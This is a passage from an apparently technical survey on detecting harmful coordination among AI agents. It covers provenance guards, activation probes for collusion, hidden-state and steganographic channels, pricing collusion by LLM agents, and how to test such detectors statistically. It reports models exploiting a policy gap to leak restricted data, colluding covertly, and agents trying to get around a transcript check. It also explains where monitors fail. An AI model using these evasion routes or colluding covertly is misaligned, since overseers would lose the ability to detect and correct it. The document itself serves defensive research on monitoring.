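The calculation assumes the 22 cases are independent, but they aren't. DeepSeek V3.2 accounts for 18 of them, because it broke the rule in all six fields of work at each of the three lower payoffs. Mistral Small 4 accounts for the other four, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini for none. If each model counted as one observation, only two would differ between the guards, and the same calculation would give p = 0.5. The tiny p-value is therefore weak evidence of how many other models would use the gap.

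A smaller test of difficult scenarios with three other models suggests that this behaviour is not unique to DeepSeek, though its frequency varies a great deal between models. Under the visible-policy guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rule in 25% of its runs and Qwen3 235B in 16.7%.

### The written instruction that also reached zero

Without any enforcement, the detailed instruction did as well as the provenance guard. Under the instruction, A never attempted a forbidden transfer. Under the provenance guard, A attempted a forbidden transfer in 51 of 384 runs, and the guard blocked every attempt. A company that looked only at these totals might conclude that it could write better instructions instead of using the guard.

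The instruction works only if the model reads the rule and follows it. These runs had at most six actions, so compaction could not remove the rule the way it did in Chen's much longer conversations. When Abdullah X varied the wording of the tasks, the violation rate was 1.7% with the detailed instruction, 10.1% with the visible-policy guard and 0% with the provenance guard. Zero violations in 384 runs is still compatible with a true rate of almost 1%.

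The provenance guard doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. It does need a correct record of the original restriction and every approval, and it must control every route by which the file can leave. The experiment was set up to meet both conditions.

There were 0 violations with the detailed instruction and 22 with the visible-policy guard, but A received different information in each treatment, so the comparison doesn't show that instructions are better than guards. Only the detailed instruction included the rule that a new label leaves the restriction in place. The visible-policy treatment revealed which record the guard checks, which may have pointed some models to the gap. An experiment that hid this information could show how much it mattered.

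After a block, A kept control and could choose another action, and most runs with a blocked attempt still finished safely. Under the provenance guard, 44 of these 51 runs finished safely and the other seven did not finish. The visible-policy guard blocked attempts in 32 runs. Of these, 22 finished safely, but A later broke the rule in eight. A blocked attempt is therefore a reason to watch the rest of the run more closely.

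A may have attempted more transfers under the provenance guard because the prompt said it could choose another action after a refusal, so it had little to lose by trying. No treatment combined the detailed instruction with the provenance guard. Together, they would probably reduce the number of attempts and stop those that remained.

Telling agents about a limit can also change what they ask for. In a separate POLIS experiment, four agents shared 100 units of computing power, and no request could count for more than 30. Agents that needed less than 30 and were trying to maximise the group's welfare asked for exactly 30 in 2 of 256 requests when the limit was hidden and in 16 of 256 when it was visible. When they were also told to request only what the task needed, none asked for exactly 30.

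### What a guard doesn't know

POLIS provides little evidence about how agents influence one another, because A made every choice in the main experiment. The run ended when A sent the task to B or C, so neither of them acted. Abdullah X also built the gap between the two policies into the test, so the visible-policy guard was certain to fail if a model used the gap. The 22 violations measure how often these models used it, not how often real software has one. The model calls for all the study's 5,280 runs cost about three dollars, so other researchers could easily repeat it with newer models and with specialists that make their own decisions.

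How well a guard works depends on how well people write the rules it enforces. Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps with descriptions of tools and their permissions written by people with different levels of skill. With expert descriptions, it blocked all attacks and the agents completed every harmless task. With descriptions written using a checklist, it blocked 90.9% of attacks. With naive descriptions, it blocked only 27.3%, and half of the harmless tasks failed. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the instruction files that developers write for agents, in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no software control to enforce them.

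Some rules are also too vague to enforce automatically. "Be careful with this data" doesn't specify which transfers software should block. Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and want precise rules only for critical actions, such as deleting files or sending data outside the company. They would leave some other constraints to human review.

Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents don't plan their paths to stay below a guard's thresholds, and considered this reasonable for the agents of March 2026. Four months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents spent days trying to get around a nonexistent check on their transcripts. Agents like these might look for a series of steps that each score low, or write code that sends data without passing it through the guard.

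Finally, a recognised act, such as an approval, widens a permission even if the person responsible wasn't paying attention. Claude Code's users accept nearly all approval prompts. If Alpha's manager approves requests just as readily, the provenance guard will let the prices go to Gamma with a valid approval on record. Kaptein and colleagues suggest asking for approval only when a policy gives a reason to, and showing the person the relevant part of the path. Alpha's manager would need to see which company C works for and that the three sentences come from the restricted price file.

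## What can be detected when agents coordinate without a readable message?

Agents can coordinate through text whose real meaning only they know, through internal model states that never become text, or with no message at all. In the Alpha and Beta example, A could tell C what Alpha charges without writing the price, by using small talk with a private meaning they have agreed on. The software might instead pass part of A's internal state directly into C's model. Or A and C might sell competing products, watch each other's public prices, and both settle on a high one.

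| How the agents coordinate | What a content classifier would receive | What a provenance record would show |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden meaning in ordinary text | Harmless small talk | That A read the price file and then wrote to C |
| Internal states passed between models | Only the actions that follow | That a transfer took place, if the platform logs it, but not what it meant |
| Parallel behaviour without communication | Prices, and any reasoning the agents write down | That each agent read the other's public prices, as any competitor would |

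The safe rule for labels would block A's small talk once A has opened the price file, but it doesn't help if the hidden message draws on unrestricted data.

### Reading the models' internal states

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, look for collusion in activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Their benchmark, NARCBench, has three parts:

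- **Core** contains 50 committee scenarios in 17 fields, such as medical ethics and auditing. Four agents discuss a case in public and vote between two options. In the collusive version, two of them have instructions to push the worse option and can plan in private first.
- **Transfer** contains six other kinds of teamwork, including code review, stock recommendations and news writing, with 36 collusive and 36 ordinary runs.
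- **Stego** contains 20 blackjack games, each in a collusive and an ordinary version. One agent keeps track of the cards and hints to a partner, through table talk, when to bet more. Each pair invents its own code. The cards are visible to everyone, so secrecy labels would not help.

The researchers trained a probe on the Core runs to give each agent a score for how much its activations resemble a colluder's. They then compared five ways of combining readings from the whole group. Suppose that four agents score 2.0, 1.6, 0.4 and 0.2:

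1. The highest score is 2.0. This method needs only one agent to stand out.
2. The average of the top two minus the average of the other two is 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5. This method assumes that exactly two agents collude.
3. A small classifier uses the scores' average, variance and range, together with the gap from method 2.
4. Another classifier reads all the agents' activations, sorted by score.
5. The last method ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another.

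Rose and colleagues know of no single best test for an unknown group of colluders, because the best test depends on how many agents collude and how strongly each one stands out. The results also varied a lot, and the table gives the AUROC of the worst and best of the five methods.

| Model | Core | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
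| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* highlights the best method's score on Stego for each model, which ranges from 0.99 to 1.00. But an operator has to choose a method before knowing the results, and for GPT-OSS one method scores 0.99 and another 0.40.

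The methods would also make a weak alarm on Transfer. With Llama and a false-positive rate of 1%, the best method caught only 38% of the collusive runs. On Stego, one method caught all of them at that rate, but the test had only 20 ordinary games, so this means it raised no false alarms in those 20. Its true false-positive rate could still be above 10%. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. When two of eight Qwen agents colluded, no method scored above 0.64 on Transfer, although scores on Stego stayed close to 1.

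Language models that read the blackjack conversations did worse than the probes, unless the prompt described what to look for. Qwen3 32B caught 1 of the 20 collusive games. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 40 games, collusive or not, when its only instruction was to watch for anything suspicious. When the prompt described card counting and gave examples of it, Claude caught all 20 with no false alarms, so the conversations did contain evidence. The fairest comparison with the probes is probably the test in which Claude received examples from Core, the data used to train the probes. With those examples, it caught 11 of 20, again with no false alarms.

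The probes need access to every agent's activations. A company that runs open models on its own computers has this access, and so does a provider for its own models. Alpha could probe A and B, but not C.

### An instruction to collude or a decision to collude?

In NARCBench, every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested this with 2,500 committee discussions. It added agents that were given the same instruction and a note saying they had declined, and these agents then refused to take part. A probe trained by NARCBench's method could not distinguish the colluders from these refusers (AUROC 0.46).

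Mohsin and Rahman then trained a better probe, using the refusers as harmless examples. It separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they rescored the same public messages without the instruction and private messages in the input. In live use, it usually raised an alarm in the round when the instruction arrived.

To isolate the decision, researchers gave all the agents the same prompt and let each choose whether to join the scheme; 1,802 joined and 560 refused. A probe trained on the clearest of these choices reached 0.98 on new scenarios. After the researchers removed the instruction, it still separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73, so the activations contain some information about the decision. The probe is not yet accurate enough to be a good alarm, since the best version caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate.

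A probe that detects instructions can still be useful, for example when an attacker has planted an instruction where the monitor cannot read it. Mohsin and Rahman also gave some agents a collusive goal through training, so no prompt mentioned it. Their instruction-detecting probe distinguished these agents from ones trained on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995. But at its original threshold, it also flagged 21% of the honest agents' runs.

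Nobody has shown that such probes reliably detect collusion that agents develop on their own. Rose and colleagues tested theirs on pairs of agents that had to judge each other's work, although a software bug kept the agents from checking that work properly. The researchers counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive, but concede that some agents may simply have judged badly. Three of the five methods performed at chance, and the best scored 0.73. A language model found open talk of collusion in the agents' justifications and reflections in only 2 of the 229 rounds.

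Mohsin and Rahman's probe also performed at chance on published runs from the same environment, but a simple classifier that counted words reached 0.89 because those agents discussed the collusion openly in their channel. The two teams used different runs and different parts of the text. An agent's official reasons for a verdict may show no sign of collusion even when its messages to a partner do.

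### Blocking or replacing the hidden message

Some systems pass a model's internal state directly to another model because this is faster than writing text. Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, propose a monitor for platforms that carry such transfers. The platform records each transferred state together with the receiver's next public action, under a shared identifier. The monitor then makes three checks:

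1. Is the state unusual compared with ordinary transfers in the same context?
2. Does it push the receiver towards a harmful action?
3. Does it contain features that are rare or absent in ordinary transfers? A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the state down into a few active features, provides this evidence.

In the strict version, a transfer sets off an alarm only if it fails all three checks. Like BlindGuard, the monitor learns only from ordinary activity.

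For the second check, the monitor compares the receiver's decision with the one it makes when the platform blocks the transfer or replaces it with an ordinary one. Suppose a receiver in an auction can bid 10 or 20. The probability that it bids 10 is 70% when it receives the suspect state and 20% when the transfer is blocked, so its average bid is 13 in the first case and 18 in the second. The score is the fall in the average bid, here 5, plus five times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The divergence is about 0.58, so the score is 5 + 2.9 = 7.9. The second term raises the score even when the probabilities change but the average bid stays the same.

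If the bids recover when the transfer is blocked, the transfer contributed to the low bids. If they also recover when an ordinary state replaces it, the transfer's content mattered, not just its arrival. If they stay low in both cases, the receiver probably had another reason to bid low.

Kaur and colleagues tested the monitor in auctions where some bidders formed a cartel to keep bids down. Its average AUROC was 0.993 when sender and receiver came from the same model family and 0.854 when they came from different families. These averages include collusion in plain text as well as in hidden states. For auctions with 25 to 100 bidders, the researchers counted only hidden-state collusion, and the AUROC was at least 0.917.

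The second check accounted for most of the detection in these larger auctions. It scored 1.000 by itself in all eight settings, while the full monitor scored slightly less in three of them. The full monitor's lowest score, 0.917, comes from six comparisons between a harmful and a harmless case, and a single tie would produce it. The second check had an advantage, because blocked transfers served both as its preferred reference and as some of the harmless cases. As Kaur and colleagues describe the method, a blocked case would be compared with itself and score zero.

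The researchers also tried to stop the cartel. Replacing the hidden states and rerunning the senders under ordinary instructions cut the share of very low bids by 47.3 percentage points, compared with 2 points from telling the cartel's members to behave. The rerun also removed the senders' instructions to collude, so the larger drop isn't the effect of the hidden message alone. The researchers used the same reruns to define normal bidding, so the bids were bound to return exactly to normal.

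The researchers had planted the signal and told the receiver to expect it, so the experiment doesn't show how well the monitor would detect a channel that agents had developed themselves. The monitor also works only if the platform can rerun a decision under the same conditions, which is easy in a simulated auction but much harder once an agent has sent an email or placed a real bid.

Researchers could use the same test on hidden meaning in text. In blackjack, for example, they could replace the hint with an ordinary remark and see whether the partner's bets still follow the cards. Rose and colleagues' strictest definition of collusion includes the condition that removing a message would have prevented the harmful act. They used a weaker definition in their experiments because a monitor can't always rerun events, but they plan to test the condition on Core.

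### Detecting collusion from its results

A monitor can also compare what the agents did with what independent agents would have done, without using messages or activations. In the blackjack games, the correlation between bets and the state of the cards averaged 0.42 for the partner who received the hints and was close to zero for everyone else.

Such a test works best when honest agents rarely produce the suspicious result. In Mohsin and Rahman's committees, a rule that flagged any vote for the colluders' preferred option reached an AUROC of 0.990. In their code reviews, where honest reviewers also sometimes approved a flawed change, the same rule caught only 15% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate. The rule works only if the colluders' preferred option is known, and it can't detect collusion before the vote.

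In markets, economic theory supplies the comparison. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had language models set prices for four firms over 200 rounds. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit. Each unit cost 1 to make. If every firm chose its best price given the others' prices, the price would be 1.33 and each firm would earn 0.08 per round. If the firms maximised their joint profit, the price would be 2.05 and each would earn 0.20. The collusion index shows where the actual profit lies between these points:

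index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (joint-maximum profit − competitive profit)

An average profit of 0.14 gives an index of about 0.5. The table shows averages for the last 50 rounds, with 20 runs per market.

| Models setting the prices | Average price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 0.24 |
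| Four GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

The GPT markets had the highest prices but a negative index, because the firms charged so much that they drove customers away. An outcome test therefore needs to include both prices and profits. An auditor who looked only at profits would see no collusion in these markets, even though their prices alone would suggest the most severe collusion of all.

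The agents' notes were a poor guide to their prices. Across all markets, DeepSeek's notes mentioned collusion in 34% of cases and Claude's in 21%, although markets run by Claude were far more collusive. GPT's notes almost never mentioned it. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine models' stated reasoning with their pricing decisions in markets with two or three firms. The most collusive model openly stated its intent to cooperate. But the model whose reasoning best matched the structure of its decisions also kept prices above the competitive level, so even accurate reasoning need not reveal collusion.

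### Agents that act alike without colluding

In Lee's experiment, all 220 Gemini agents opened at exactly 3.00 and all 220 Claude agents at exactly 2.50, before any of them had seen a competitor's price. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00, and each firm earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. The four firms in each of these markets had started from the same default and stayed there, but an auditor might mistake them for a cartel because their prices were identical.

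Even the profitable high prices may not have been collusion in the usual sense. A firm that cut its price to 1.50 while its rivals stayed at 2.05 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. In the standard account, colluding firms don't do this because they expect their rivals to punish them with price cuts. After round 30, however, Gemini agents cut their price after only 22% of new undercuts and Claude agents after 18%. The agents may have kept prices high mostly through inertia. Customers paid too much either way, but a regulator would find no agreement between the agents.

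A shared model can cost a seller money without making any one bidder look unusual. Suppose that two bidders each bid a uniformly random amount between 0 and 1, and the higher bidder wins and pays that bid. The seller receives 2/3 on average if the bids are independent, but only 1/2 on average if they are always equal. Each bidder's own bids follow the same distribution in both cases, so only a test that compares the bidders can distinguish them.

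Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, looked for this effect in 20 models from 19 developers, under three prompts each. They removed the part of each bid that public information could explain. The remaining parts had a correlation of 0.053 between agents that used the same model and 0.0001 between agents that used different ones. The same-model effect is small, but its 95% interval, 0.030 to 0.078, excludes zero.

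In practice, a correlation this small could not be distinguished from the correlations between honest bidders. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids by 39 bidders in auctions on the Ethereum blockchain. To wrongly flag only 5% of honest pairs, a test would have to ignore correlations below a threshold of 0.50 to 0.81, depending on how the researchers cleaned the data. More data would not lower this threshold, because honest bidders do behave alike. One operator may also lawfully run several bidders, which produces the same pattern as a conspiracy. The researchers therefore recommend counting independent decision-makers instead of trying to prove collusion. Linking 40 bidding identities to 23 operators made a standard measure of market concentration about three and a half times as high. Such a count requires knowing who runs each bidder, which depends on provenance.

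A badly chosen comparison can also create false evidence of coordination. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) studied agents that had used a German wiki as a message board. He counted pairs of edits that different agents made to the same page within a short time, then shuffled the agents' names to estimate how many such pairs would occur by chance. The first result looked highly significant, but he had accidentally excluded every pair by the same agent before the test. After he corrected this, edits close together in time came from the same agent more often than chance would predict. The agents' posts openly showed that they were coordinating, but this statistic could not detect it.

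An auditor who can experiment on the agents, or on copies of them, can do better than look for similarity:

| Comparison | Result that suggests a shared cause | Result that suggests coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the agents' first moves, before they have observed each other | They already act alike | They start apart and converge |
| Block the channel, or hide competitors' past prices | They still act alike | The similarity weakens |
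| Give one agent a different model | The similarity disappears | The similarity persists |
| Make one firm undercut the others | The others carry on as before | The others cut their prices for a while, then return to the high price |

No single row can distinguish between the two explanations. Agents that share a model may also find it easier to coordinate, so similarity that disappears when one model changes is compatible with both. In Lee's markets, the average index was 0.31 with mixed models and 0.40 with a single model, which was not a significant difference. The highest index came from a mixture of Gemini and Claude, so a shared model can't fully explain high prices.

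An auditor could also test for collusion by telling one agent to care only about the next few rounds. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) presents a model in which an impatient agent has more to gain from undercutting, so differences in patience make collusion harder to sustain. If the high price came from a shared default instead, the instruction should affect the price less. A regulator who has only past prices can't run any of these experiments without the cooperation of the companies that operate the agents.

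## How should a detector of harmful coordination be tested?

A regulator may have only past prices, but a company that builds or buys a detector can run experiments on it first. For Alpha, a full test would have seven steps:

1. Name the protected property. Here, no message based on the price file may go to another company unless the sales manager has already approved that company and the sender has permission to share the prices.
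2. Fix the observation view. List exactly what the monitor receives, such as the text of the five messages, or the text plus a register of whose agent each one is.
3. Build harmful and harmless cases that differ as little as possible.
4. Choose the unit of counting: a message, a run, or a whole campaign of related runs.
5. Decide how many false alarms are acceptable, and set the alarm threshold on data that the final test does not use.
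6. Let attackers who know about the monitor try to get past it.
7. Replay some runs with one relation removed, to see whether the harm or the alarm depended on it.

The order matters because the early steps fix choices that a tester could otherwise adjust after seeing the results.

### The property and the view

A test needs a definition of harm that doesn't rely on the clues the monitor uses. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, examined DonkeyRail, a public detector meant to catch planted instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent. It flags an agent's reply if the reply closely resembles a document the agent has read. In the data that came with the detector, a reply counted as infected if it contained a certain phrase. Against this label, the detector had an AUROC of 0.998.

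Xiao measured the harm directly. An email agent read a planted instruction to do a small sum, its reply went to a second agent, and the second agent's reply went to a third. The first reply counted as harmful only if both later agents did the sum with new numbers, so copying an earlier answer was not enough. Of 72 replies by the model GPT-6 Luna, 19 were harmful, and the detector's AUROC was 0.72. The two tests used different replies, so the label may explain only part of the drop. But Xiao also proves that a perfect score against a stand-in label guarantees nothing about the harm itself:

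1. Suppose the detector's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the stand-in label marks every reply that scores above 0.5. The AUROC against this label is 1.
2. Suppose the label agrees with the real harm in a share *a* of cases, whatever the score.
3. The AUROC against the real harm is then *a*. If the label is right 60% of the time, the AUROC is 0.6, and if it is always wrong, the AUROC is 0.

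The software that labels runs as harmful or harmless also needs testing. For *DEPUTYBENCH*, Zhao and Lin (2026) wrote checks that determine whether an agent in a simulated company did something it had no permission to do. On 284 cases that other AI agents had written to expose errors, an early version of the checks was right in 178 and a revised version in 266. Such errors matter most when false alarms are rare. If one in 100 cases labeled harmless is really harmful, a perfect monitor will appear to have a false-positive rate of 1%.

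To measure how much a wider view helps a detector, a tester has to keep everything else the same. In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) divided protected records among several agents and gave the same 480 forbidden actions to two reviewers. The reviewer that read the pieces one at a time let 413 through, while the one that read them together let none through. Each allowed 459 of 480 permitted actions. Since only the view differed, it must explain the gap. However, the researchers had chosen pieces that would each pass inspection, so the result doesn't show how often a reviewer reading pieces separately would miss forbidden actions in practice.

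### Matched pairs

In the Alpha and Beta example, the tester can vary C's principal and the wording separately. Suppose that in the new wording B answers, "The list price is 50 euros a pump, the trade pays 40, and this is valid to the end of March", and A forwards this to C. There are then four runs:

| Run | Wording | C works for | Breaks the rule? | Classifier that sees only text | Provenance monitor that works |
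|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | Beta | No | Score x | No alarm |
| 2 | Original | Gamma | Yes | Score x | Alarm |
| 3 | New | Beta | No | Score y | No alarm |
| 4 | New | Gamma | Yes | Score y | Alarm |

Runs 1 and 2 contain the same words, so the classifier must give them the same score, and at any threshold it gets exactly one of them right. If it instead flags each run at random with probability f, it gets both right with probability f(1 − f), which is at most 25%. Alpha can build similar pairs by moving the approval from 10:00 to 10:10 or by removing A's permission to share.

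Xiao built 64 pairs of cases with identical text and opposite permissions. A rule that used only the text was right in 64 of the 128 cases, and a checker that consulted the permission was right in all 128. The checker's score confirms that the permission was the only information missing from the text, but it doesn't show how well a trained monitor would use the permission, because the checker just looked up the answer.

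These pairs also help find mistakes in the test. If a text-only classifier gets clearly more than half of them right, something in the files must reveal the answer, such as a file name, a time stamp or, in Sun and colleagues' data, a standard opening. Cases that are not word-for-word copies should at least be similar in length, because length alone was almost enough to score well on R-Judge.

Runs 2 and 4 differ only in wording. A provenance monitor that raises an alarm in run 2 but not in run 4 has failed to connect the price file to the message in run 4, perhaps because it searches for copied text. A monitor that raises an alarm in run 3 but not in run 1 probably treats any text it can't trace as hostile, and would stop a lot of harmless work. Abdullah X made a similar comparison by phrasing each task in three ways. The three phrasings led to the same result, a violation or none, in 63.5%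 of cases without any rules and in all cases with the provenance guard.

Alpha should also test what happens when the deciding record is missing, such as the register's entry for C. Zhao and Lin tried this on agents rather than monitors. The agents carried out a forbidden action in 3.5% of runs when the records showed it was forbidden, and in 10.3% when the researchers removed those records. Four privacy tasks accounted for 61 of the 100 actions taken without the records, so the problem may be much smaller in other kinds of work. Changing irrelevant details, such as names and the order of records, made almost no difference. A monitor that can't find C in the register should hold the message until someone has checked.

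A pair should count as a success only if the monitor prevents the forbidden action and allows the permitted one to be completed. Zhang and colleagues write this as C = (1 − D) × A, where D is 1 if the forbidden action happens and A is 1 if the permitted one is completed. A monitor that blocks everything has D = 0 and A = 0, so it scores 0. One of their reviewers recognised sensitive data by its type and withheld most of the forbidden values, but it got no pairs right because it failed to deliver the permitted values.

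Scoring models by pairs can also reverse their ranking. In Zhao and Lin's main test, GPT-6 Astra avoided harm in 99.1% of forbidden cases and Gemini 4 in 98.2%. But Astra handled both halves correctly in only 83.3% of pairs, compared with 92.6% for Gemini. *ResidualAuth* (2026) used pairs to test agents that serve several people. Software that controlled what each agent could read improved privacy for the model Gemma but made it less useful, which a test of privacy alone would have missed.

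### Setting the threshold on separate data

A threshold that produces few false alarms on one set of harmless cases may produce many on another. Xiao chose a threshold at which DonkeyRail raised no alarms on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models. On new replies, with different request templates and document formats, it flagged 15 of 192 from GPT-6 Luna and 69 of 192 from GPT-6.1 Sol. The stricter threshold also reduced the number of harmful replies DonkeyRail caught from 11 of 19 to 1. A tester should therefore keep whole templates and scenarios out of the data used to set the threshold, because holding back only some messages leaves near-copies of the test messages in that data.

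The false-positive rate also depends on the mix of harmless work. At its original threshold, DonkeyRail flagged the following replies from Luna:

| What the user asked for | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|
| An ordinary acknowledgement | 0 of 48 |
| A paraphrase | 2 of 48 |
| Reuse of a template | 31 of 48 |
| A quotation | 37 of 48 |

The overall false-positive rate is 36%. In an office where 90% of replies were acknowledgements, 5% reused a template and 5% contained a quotation, the rate would be about 7%. If the tester publishes the rate for each kind of work, a company can calculate the rate for its own mix of work, then use its own base rate to work out how many alarms would be correct.

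The tester should also count the alarms instead of estimating error rates. Xiao found that the developers' software had estimated them by interpolating between thresholds, which gave wrong figures for all 21 versions of the detector. For one version, the reported false-positive rate was 50%, but the detector had flagged 23 of 1,500 harmless cases, or 1.5%.

### What common measures hide

NIST's *New Report*, in which the US standards institute announced a guide to evaluation statistics, lists problems common to AI benchmarks, including unstated assumptions and the confusion of different notions of performance. Tests of coordination have several versions of these problems:

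| Measure | What it can hide | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Whether it counts agents, messages or runs | The unit, and what counts as success |
| Recall per campaign | That long campaigns give the monitor many chances | False alarms per harmless run of the same length |
| Recall per message | That catching one message may stop a whole campaign | Recall per campaign |
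| Time to detection | Missed attacks, and alarms that came too late | Share of attacks caught before the harm |
| Realised violations | Attempts that a guard blocked | Attempted violations |
| Safe completion after a block | How much work was completed in all the other runs | Safe completion across all runs |

According to Yang and colleagues, 13 of the 44 evaluations of multi-agent security in their review calculated an attack success rate, but the rates counted different things. Suppose an attacker runs ten campaigns, each against five agents. Twelve of the 50 agents obey the attacker, at least one agent obeys in six campaigns, and two campaigns leak data. The attack success rate is 24% per agent, 60% if a campaign counts as a success when any agent obeys, and 20% if it counts only when data leaks.

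Recall per campaign can make a useless monitor look good. A monitor that flags 5% of messages at random will flag at least one message in 64% of 20-message campaigns, but also in 64% of harmless runs of the same length.

Neither average time to detection nor recall alone shows how many leaks a monitor prevents. Suppose that in each of ten leaks, the prices leave Alpha at step 4. A monitor that catches two of the leaks, both at step 2, has a better average time than one that catches nine at step 3, but it prevents seven fewer leaks. A third monitor that catches all ten at step 5 has perfect recall but prevents none, because the prices have already left.

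The numbers of attempted and realised violations can also differ greatly, as they did under the provenance guard in POLIS. To count attempts, the software has to log what the agents propose separately from what it carries out. Zhang and colleagues also logged every executed action, because a later legitimate action can overwrite the effects of an attack and make the system's final state look clean. The log wasn't sufficient by itself either, since in one of their tests a guard prevented the targeted action in all 24 runs, yet four runs still ended in a state that broke the benchmark's security rules.

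Agents that make fewer forbidden proposals aren't necessarily safer either. When Zhang and colleagues added an agent that only passed messages on, forbidden proposals became rarer, but so did completed permitted actions. Rates of safe completion after a block are hard to compare across guards, including the two in POLIS, because each guard blocks a different set of runs.

### How to read a zero

A monitor that misses no attacks in a test may still miss some in use. If its true miss rate is p and the n attacks are independent, the chance of a perfect result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

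p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives this formula for false alarms, but it applies equally to misses. When n is above 30, the limit is close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this shortcut in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

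| Failures observed | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 13.9% |
| 0 of 50 | 5.8% |
| 0 of 299 | 1.0% |
| 0 of 384 | 0.8% |
| 0 of 2,995 | 0.1% |

Published limits are often a little higher because researchers use a two-sided interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance at each end. In *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, 0 of 50 attacks got past the decoding monitor, which by this method is compatible with a true rate as high as 7.1%. Abdullah X uses a similar two-sided method and gives a limit of 0.99% for 0 violations in 384 runs.

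All these limits assume that the runs are independent, and related runs often aren't. The 384 POLIS runs consist of 96 scenarios, each tried with four models. If runs of the same scenario tend to end alike, 96 is a safer sample size, and the limit rises to 3.1%. The runs provide only four observations for estimating how many other models would break the rule, one for each model tested. Even if the four were a random sample of models, the fact that none broke the rule would be compatible with about half of all models breaking it.

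Dividing the same data more finely lowers the calculated upper limit on the false-alarm rate without adding evidence. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a test with nothing to detect produced no false alarms in 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9%. Counting the same data as 54 smaller cells lowers the limit to 5.4%, but the paper reports that figure only as a description and bases its conclusion on the 20 components.

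When failures are rare, even a large test with no failures does little to distinguish one failure rate from another half as high. Kaur (2026) makes this comparison in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A result of no failures on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it gives almost no reason to prefer the lower rate.

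### Attackers who know the monitor

An attacker who can observe a monitor will look for cases that the test set doesn't contain. The tester should state what the attackers know and how many times they may try. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the attackers know the system's design, prompts and detectors, but can't change the access rules or the software that enforces them. Brown and colleagues let attackers see the monitor's scores, whereas Hagag and colleagues used fixed attacks.

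A failed attack is evidence for a monitor only if the attack would have succeeded against a worse one. Kaur makes this argument about tests of AI models, and the arithmetic is the same for monitors. Let w be the attack's success rate against a weak monitor and s its success rate against a strong one. A failure is then (1 − s)/(1 − w) times as likely if the monitor is strong:

| Success against a weak monitor (w) | Success against a strong monitor (s) | How much a failed attack favours "strong" |
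|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 times |
| 90% | 90% | 1 time, so no evidence |
| 5% | 1% | 1.04 times |

A tester can estimate w by running the same attackers against a monitor with known weaknesses. If they can't beat that monitor, their failure against the new one is only weak evidence that it works. Repeated failures strengthen the evidence only to the extent that the attempts are independent, so ten failed variants of one idea count for less than ten failed attacks based on unrelated ideas.

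Once developers repair the monitor in response to an attack, that attack becomes part of the development data. The final test therefore needs attackers who did not take part in earlier rounds. Kaur considers it an important open question how much adaptive attacks can reveal about very rare failures.

### Replaying a run with one relation removed

If a provenance graph shows that C's bid depended on A's message, this means only that C had read the message before bidding, not that the message caused the bid. Perhaps the customer's tender set a maximum price of 48 euros, and C would have bid 48 anyway. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend testing any claimed path by replaying the run or removing part of it.

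For example, Alpha could copy the state of the system just before step 4 and let C bid 20 times with A's message and 20 times without it. If C bids 48 euros in 18 runs with the message and in 17 without it, the message made little or no difference. If C bids 48 euros in 18 runs with the message but in only 3 without it, the message probably caused the bid. A single replay would not be enough, because a language model can act differently on the same input.

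Researchers have built several forms of this test, which answer slightly different questions:

- *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run and carries out all the later steps again. It holds a step responsible if at least one of several replacements turns the failure into a success. Trying more replacements makes such a result more likely, so the number of attempts matters. Where the software can't run the later steps, a prediction takes their place, which is weaker evidence.
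- *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the same agent take the step again and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. This shows how much depended on that particular choice, and the method can also estimate the joint effect of several steps.
- *EDGE* (2026) repairs an early error and checks whether a later one disappears. It keeps all tool outputs at their original values and counts only the runs in which the repair worked.

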